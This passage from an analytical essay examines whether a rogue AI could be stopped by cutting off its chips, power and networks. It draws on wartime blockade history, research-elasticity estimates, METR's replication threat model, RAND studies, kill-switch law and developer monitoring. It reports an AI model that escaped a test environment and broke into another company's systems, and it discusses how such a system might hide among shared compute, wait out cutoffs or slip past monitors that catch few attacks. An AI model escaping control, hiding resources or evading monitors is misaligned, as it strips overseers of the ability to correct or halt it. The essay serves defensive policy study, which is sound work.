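These shares are changing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's compute grew 2.6 times in the year to late 2026, and its capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times. At that rate of compute growth, the stock would pass 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, and a hundred thousand copies at one H100e each would need about 0.2 per cent of it. The share of the world's chips needed for survival is therefore falling, but the share needed to keep up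 with frontier training is rising because training runs have been growing faster than the stock.

### How large the cushion would be

Suppose a rogue AI could use as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and had no customers. If it only needed to run a thousand copies, it could lose 99.9 per cent of its chips and still run them all. Even if each copy needed ten H100e, it could lose 99.4 per cent.

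A rogue AI that had to keep a hundred thousand copies running could lose 94 per cent of its computing power if each copy needed one H100e, but only 43 per cent if each needed ten. If it had to match OpenAI's research, it could give up only the computing power that OpenAI used to serve customers, which was half the total. The same loss of chips could therefore be trivial or crippling, depending on the system's aims, which an attacker may not know.

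These percentages also treat the uses as independent, as the fuel example did. A few copies left running after a deep cut could keep the system going, but they would take much longer to do any work that depended on the other copies.

### Whether cleverer research can replace compute

A rogue AI cut off from new chips could still try to improve by thinking harder about the experiments it can still run. How well that would work depends on how easily thinking, which economists call cognitive labour, can replace research compute. This is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

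Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on research effort and on how hard new ideas are to find. Research effort combines compute and labour in the same kind of formula that economists used for German gas. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, extra labour can keep raising research effort even when compute is fixed. If it is below 1, the available compute sets a ceiling on research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed staff of human researchers would also have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

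The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was estimated from their prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the decade. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should not. The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour replaced each other easily.

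Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that researchers have to test methods at close to the size of the models they are building, so each useful experiment needs more compute as those models grow. It therefore uses the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. Although computing became cheaper, the cost of one experiment rose faster than wages. The model gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean fixed proportions.

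The difference matters a great deal to a rogue AI short of chips. Suppose compute and labour each account for half of research spending, and the AI loses 90 per cent of its research compute but none of its cognitive labour. Its research effort falls by about 54 per cent if the elasticity is 2.58, and by 90 per cent if it is zero.

#### Weak data behind both answers

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their staff numbers did not separate researchers from other employees. Their two models gave the same conflicting answers in every variation they tried, so the result depends on which model is right.

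The figures for research compute are the weakest. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because the number of large experiments in their data never changes. That estimate therefore depends on changes in staff numbers and contains no separate information about experiments. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and other research, not to final training runs. The Information and Epoch AI may be defining research and training differently.

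The first model has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out a sign that it is incomplete. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

#### Newer evidence

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between technology that lets AI systems get more research done with each chip and technology that lets them take over tasks only humans could do before. Its model treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that still need humans slow the rest, however many copies of the AI are running. A rogue AI without human colleagues would be worse off than a laboratory in this respect, because nobody would do those tasks. But the paper deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop progress, so it does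 not resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

Developers' own results, such as DeepSeek's gains with little extra training compute, offer some evidence that better methods can replace compute. But DeepSeek needed experiments to find those methods, and a rogue AI would have to do without experiments.

Any new estimate will also have to include the work of AI systems. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI had contributed no research labour before 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

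Replacing experiments with thought might save a rogue AI a lot of chips, but not all the chips the experiments used, because thinking takes compute too. By Dean's figures, doubling the number of AI researchers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the company's compute, while doubling their experiments would take 35 per cent. If the first of Whitfill and Wu's models is right, a rogue AI could cut its experiments heavily and recover much of the loss by running more copies. If the second is right, research would be among the first uses to suffer in a shortage, and the system would have to manage with roughly the abilities it already had.

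### From replication to rogue deployments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, made an early attempt to think through these needs. In 2023 it introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and adjusts to new circumstances, according to the copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki. The analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, followed in November 2024. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of rogue agents. METR still gave lower priority to a separate test for replication and concentrated on more general abilities, such as acting independently and adapting.

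Two things have changed since then. First, the world has much more AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 alone, so running a given number of copies now takes a much smaller share of it.

The danger seems most likely to begin in the second case, inside the AI's developer. In the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, the agents were mostly running on compute that their developers owned or rented. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of whether AI systems could already start "rogue deployments", meaning unauthorised copies running inside the companies that made them.

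A system in that position would not need to earn money or find a data centre, because its developer would already be paying for the compute. The relevant measure would then be its share of the developer's compute. If each copy used one H100e, a thousand copies would have taken about 0.06 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a hundred thousand would have taken about 6 per cent.

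A rogue AI would also depend, at least at first, on equipment that other people control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommends that governments keep track of compute. Global estimates are too rough to reveal a rogue AI's use. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and that uncertainty covers far more compute than a hundred thousand copies of the AI would use. The companies that run the data centres are much better placed to notice.

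## Whether narrow needs make a rogue AI harder to starve

A rogue AI would have narrow needs compared with a country at war. It would need few kinds of input, mainly chips, electricity and a network connection. That would make it easier to starve, because every one of them is essential and the attacker knows what to cut. But it might also need only a small amount of each, out of a huge supply that other people use, which would make it harder to starve.

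A traveller in a desert with one flask and a villager beside a large river both need water, and neither has a substitute for it. An enemy can stop the traveller by puncturing the flask, but to make the villager go thirsty, he would have to dry up the river or keep the villager away from it.

### Drawing on a shared pool

The invented country used 100 units of fuel, and its arms factories needed 25 of them. Suppose one adversary owns only 25 units and needs them all. Another also needs 25 units, but draws them from a pool of 100, most of which other people use. The attacker cuts both supplies by the same percentage.

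| Share of supply cut | Left for the adversary with its own 25 units | Left for the adversary using the pool | Left for the pool's other users (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| 40% | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 75% | 6.25 | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Even the smallest cut hurts an adversary that relies on its own supply of 25 units. An adversary that draws 25 units from a shared pool of 100 loses nothing until the pool has shrunk by more than 75 per cent, because other users absorb the shortage first. To take 5 units from it, the attacker must first take 75 from everyone else. A thousand copies of a rogue AI might need about 0.006 per cent of the world's chips, so the world's supply would have to shrink by more than 99.99 per cent before they ran short.

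The table assumes that the adversary always gets its 25 units first. The German government gave arms factories that priority, but a rogue AI would have to outbid other users or use chips without their owners' knowledge. If a 40 per cent shortage cut every user's supply by the same proportion, the AI would be left with 15 units, the same as if it had owned its supply.

The table also assumes that the attacker can only shrink the pool as a whole. This was roughly true of a blockading navy, which could keep nitrates out of Germany but could not enter the country and take them only from the shell factories. A data centre operator, however, could unplug particular chips or servers while the rest of the building keeps its power, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. A defender who knew which chips the system was using could take away those 25 units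 and leave the other 75 alone. The size of the world's chip supply therefore protects a rogue AI only while the defender cannot tell its chips from everyone else's. Olson never considered an adversary of this kind, so this conclusion extends his reasoning.

### Why it might be hard to starve

A rogue AI has no population to wear down. German civilians grew hungry and tired, and by 1944 their government was afraid to take more from them, whereas a chip still works as well after a year idle. But Germany also took much of what it diverted to its war effort from civilians and foreign workers, and a rogue AI would have no such people to draw on. It would still need technicians and suppliers, who could stop work once they knew whom they were serving, while German workers mostly stayed at their posts even after they had lost faith in victory.

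A rogue AI could also wait out the cutoff. A blockaded country has to feed people every day, but a stored copy of an AI can sit idle until governments lift their emergency measures, and then start again. The Allies had a similar problem at the Leuna fuel plant, which restarted whenever the bombers stayed away long enough.

An adversary has reason to wait only if it doesn't expect its position to get worse. Japan attacked in 1941 because its oil was running down. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI system might likewise take significant risks if it knew its developer would soon replace it.

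Fast adaptation would also help a rogue AI. British farmers needed a season to turn pasture into wheat fields, whereas software can reassign chips from one task to another almost at once. That speed avoids the losses a country suffers while it reorganises, but it doesn't increase the resources available to divert. Leuna's output fell despite quick repairs because the bombers kept coming back. An AI that cannot make chips can only reassign the ones it has, and it will soon run out of better ways to use them.

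### What a shutdown would cost everyone else

The pool's other users include the defender's own hospitals, banks and factories. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work that depends on a model could stop overnight if the model became unavailable. Another executive expects small companies to suffer most, because they are likely to rely on the same few models. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that a shutdown could disrupt critical services. Some data centres also run important non-AI computing, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping the two in separate buildings.

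Past plans to cut off an enemy's trade have also threatened the attacker's own economy. Broadberry and Vonyó think Admiral Fisher's plan to collapse world trade would have hurt Britain as well as Germany. In 2022 the German government kept buying Russian gas because it feared an embargo would damage German industry.

But the German forecasts were mostly too gloomy, and forecasts of the harm from an AI shutdown could be too gloomy for the same reason, since a society that switches off part of its computing can reallocate the rest. If a government closed half of its AI data centres and their owners moved the most valuable work to the other half, the country would lose the least valuable half of its AI use, which is worth less than half of the total. Companies that sell AI would also have a motive to exaggerate the damage, as buyers of cheap Russian gas did. No country has tried a shutdown on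 that scale, so this is only an inference from the gas case.

The defender can reallocate only if someone has time to decide which work matters and a way to move it. Cutting power to a whole region stops operating theatres and advertising companies alike. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for such losses with plans for food, medicine and backup power, which in Olson's terms would give the defender its own cushion. Gruetzemacher expects these preparations to make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and so to make the threat of one more credible to a system estimating its chances of success.

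### Why it might be easy to starve

If a rogue AI had only a few chips and needed all of them, it would be like the German air force in 1944, which had to choose between training pilots and flying missions. An AI running thousands of copies of itself could pause most of them, unless its aims required them all.

German engineers could replace many ball bearings with plain bearings, but an AI model has no substitute for processors. Chinese developers have shown that better methods can get more work out of each chip, but a model still needs chips to run. It also needs electricity, although that can come from many sources. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, reports two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

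People also make the hardware, in a small number of factories. Germany's synthetic fuel likewise came from a few large plants, and its air force was short of petrol within months of the first raids on them. But chips last for years, so closing the chip factories would be more like halting locomotive production than cutting off coal. It would do little immediate harm to a system that did not need to grow.

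A system trying to grow fast would be much more exposed to supply cuts. If it needed 90 of the pool's 100 units, a cut of more than 10 per cent would leave it short even if other users went without. Germany used up its cushion in a similar way when the ambitious Hindenburg Programme put munitions ahead of farms and railways. Training a leading AI model also takes many chips in one place, which are harder to hide than a few scattered ones. The system could stop trying to grow and shrink again, but forcing it to do so would already be a partial success for the defender.

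### Ending the system

A defender might cut off a rogue AI's inputs to end it, slow its growth, or gain time for other measures. Ending it is the hardest of these aims, because every running copy has to lose its chips or power and someone has to find every stored copy.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that runs only in data centres, but leaves open whether a shutdown is technically possible once the system has spread widely across personal computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the simple case for an off switch: that people will notice the danger in time, trace it to equipment they can reach, and stop it without creating a worse hazard. Even if all three hold, other systems may still carry out instructions that the model issued before it stopped, as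 the legal study *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that stopping a rogue AI would be as hard as many people fear. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. He also argues that technical efforts to keep AI systems easy to shut down have greatly reduced their performance. His criticism is a useful check on studies that assume a system is already beyond reach, since those studies cannot show how likely a system is to get that far.

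One such study is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Vermeer assumes an AI system that threatens humanity and has spread, or soon will spread, around the world. He assesses three responses that the United States might carry out quickly, alone and worldwide.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that one explosion would deliver a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings that house large numbers of chips might shield them even as the pulses wrecked the power lines that people depend on. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might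 retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met.

Shutting down the global Internet could stop a rogue AI's copies from spreading and coordinating, but the network has no central off switch. It has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The United States might find it easier to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers. Vermeer doubts that this would stop a capable system. In a shutdown, people would lose payments, traffic control and many industrial controls, and would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the Internet.

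The third response is to release specialised AI programs that find copies of the system and delete them. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options and would do less damage to infrastructure. But they are still speculative, and a program strong enough to defeat a rogue AI might be hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. His findings are therefore discouraging about stopping a system that has already spread, but have little bearing on one that is still in a known place.

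Gruetzemacher covers both situations by sorting responses to a hostile system into three classes.

| Class | Typical measures | Harm to people from the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, shutting down at most one facility | Limited, with no serious restriction of critical infrastructure |
| 1 | Closing groups of data centres, cutting networks, disabling robots | Severe economic damage and possibly the collapse of supply chains |
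| 2 | Shutting down power and production over wide areas | Loss of medical care, food and water, likely affecting billions |

Under this framework, a government should use a class of measures only when the damage from the AI roughly matches the damage the measures would do. Gruetzemacher expects few cases to fall between closing one data centre and imposing much wider restrictions, because a system that has left its original site has probably gone to many others. The harm to people could therefore jump as soon as the system escapes. Class 1 measures also work only if authorities can reach the infrastructure the system uses, and Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated adversary may have moved elsewhere.

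On this evidence, cutting off inputs could end a rogue AI early on, while it still runs on equipment that the defender can identify. Later, a cutoff could at best contain the AI while people or other programs removed the remaining copies. That removal would still be necessary, just as armies still had to occupy Germany after its economy had collapsed.

### Slowing its growth

Reallocation could help a defender who wants only to slow a rogue AI down. In wartime it frustrated attackers because it shifted the damage from arms factories to civilians. A rogue AI that valued its survival most would protect a few running copies and cut back on research and training, the activities that would make it more dangerous. That is the slowdown the defender wanted. This is an inference from the historical cases, and it fails if the AI has different priorities. It might pause most of its copies to keep a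 training run going, favoring one use over another as Alibaba did when, by its technical leader's account, it put its customers ahead of its research.

Governments would need a way to keep large numbers of chips out of the system's reach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, for chips that work only with a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against deliberate attack, and countries would have to agree to build them into every advanced chip. Licensing would do little harm to other people if authorities withdrew licences only from chips they suspected the system was using. Existing chips that don't need a licence would keep running, so a scheme that covered only new chips would take years to reach most of the world's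 supply.

Vermeer discusses a more speculative method he calls "digital vermin", sophisticated programs that would break into the computers a rogue AI is using, adapt to each new system and occupy the processors with useless calculations. In the shared-pool example, they would use up the spare units without destroying them. They might also crowd out ordinary users, and Vermeer is unsure whether they could compete with a capable AI. Defenders would have the advantage of running their own AI tools in whole data centres, while a rogue AI would have to gather computing power from many scattered machines.

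Slowing a rogue AI's growth seems more realistic than eliminating it, because the defender only has to keep it away from large clusters of chips, not find every copy. A government could lose this advantage if it acted as gradually as the United States did with its chip controls on China, because a rogue AI would probably use the time at least as well as Chinese developers did.

### Buying time

Economic attacks have usually worked slowly. Even after the heavy raids on the German railways began, arms production took about three months to fall sharply. Much of such a delay comes from producers drawing on stocks. Nobody can stockpile compute, because the hours a chip spends idle can't be used later. Switching off a data centre could therefore work much faster than a blockade, since the copies of the AI running there stop once the mains and backup power are off.

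A self-improving system could also act faster than any wartime government. Dean's forecast for 2027 has copies of an advanced AI thinking at 50 times human speed, so each copy would do almost a year's thinking in a week. But thinking faster would not get a chip factory built any sooner, and if research needs large experiments, the system would have to wait for those too. Its advantage would be greatest in planning, writing software and finding weaknesses in computer networks, all of which it could do before anyone had decided to switch it off.

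#### Deciding what to unplug

RAND's crisis exercise suggests that the decision could take much longer than the shutdown. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour scenario, starting in spring 2025. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the American president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

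At first the players didn't know who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but if a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks before it spread. They found out only in the second half, set a week later, when AI agents had already spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In all four runs, players questioned whether the United States could shut down computer-controlled machines on a wide scale. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest ones, but they didn't know which those were. They also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug and for estimates of how emergency measures would affect society. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

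The scenario's designers decided in advance that the agents would spread that widely, so the players' pessimism is not independent evidence that a real system could. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis. It also involved some of the same people as the other studies, since Vermeer helped write it and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's assessment.

Even officials who knew what to unplug might lack the authority to do it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly. If its operator refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court. This finding matters most for a moderately dangerous system on hardware that authorities can identify, which is the case where Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful. A cut would also do the least harm to other people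 in that case.

Members of Congress introduced several bills on the subject in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. According to *The Law of Stop*, it lists four measures, from stopping a model's output to shutting down the whole system, and requires developers to preserve the model and its operating records. The developer would therefore still have a stored copy after a shutdown, which is useful to investigators but means the system would still exist. *The Law of Stop* also finds that none of the proposals it examines specifies which servers, chips or power supply to turn off. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but not how to do it.

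#### Pausing first

Developers can act sooner because they control the machines. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring program that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Eventually, OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

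Making a pause the default removes much of the delay that the RAND players struggled with. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidents, modelled on the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. They cause little disruption because people can reset them quickly. For a system that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers measures that stay in force until someone has checked that the threat is gone, since a quick reset would give the system another chance. A pause of a few hours at one developer would also harm other people far less than a regional power cut. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a still more selective tool, which can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need.

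Half an hour is short by the standards of economic warfare, but a system thinking at 50 times human speed could do 25 hours of human thinking in that time. The time before the alarm matters even more. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company worked this out itself, for an incident it already understood, and monitors may do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before.

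Delaying a rogue AI is easier than ending it or holding back its growth, because a short, local interruption is enough. The delay helps only if people use it to find copies, repair weaknesses and agree on what to do next, and if the interruption doesn't disable the networks they need for that work. Defenders also have to notice the system before it moves elsewhere. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each. Axios reports that the monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten attempts and 20 in none.
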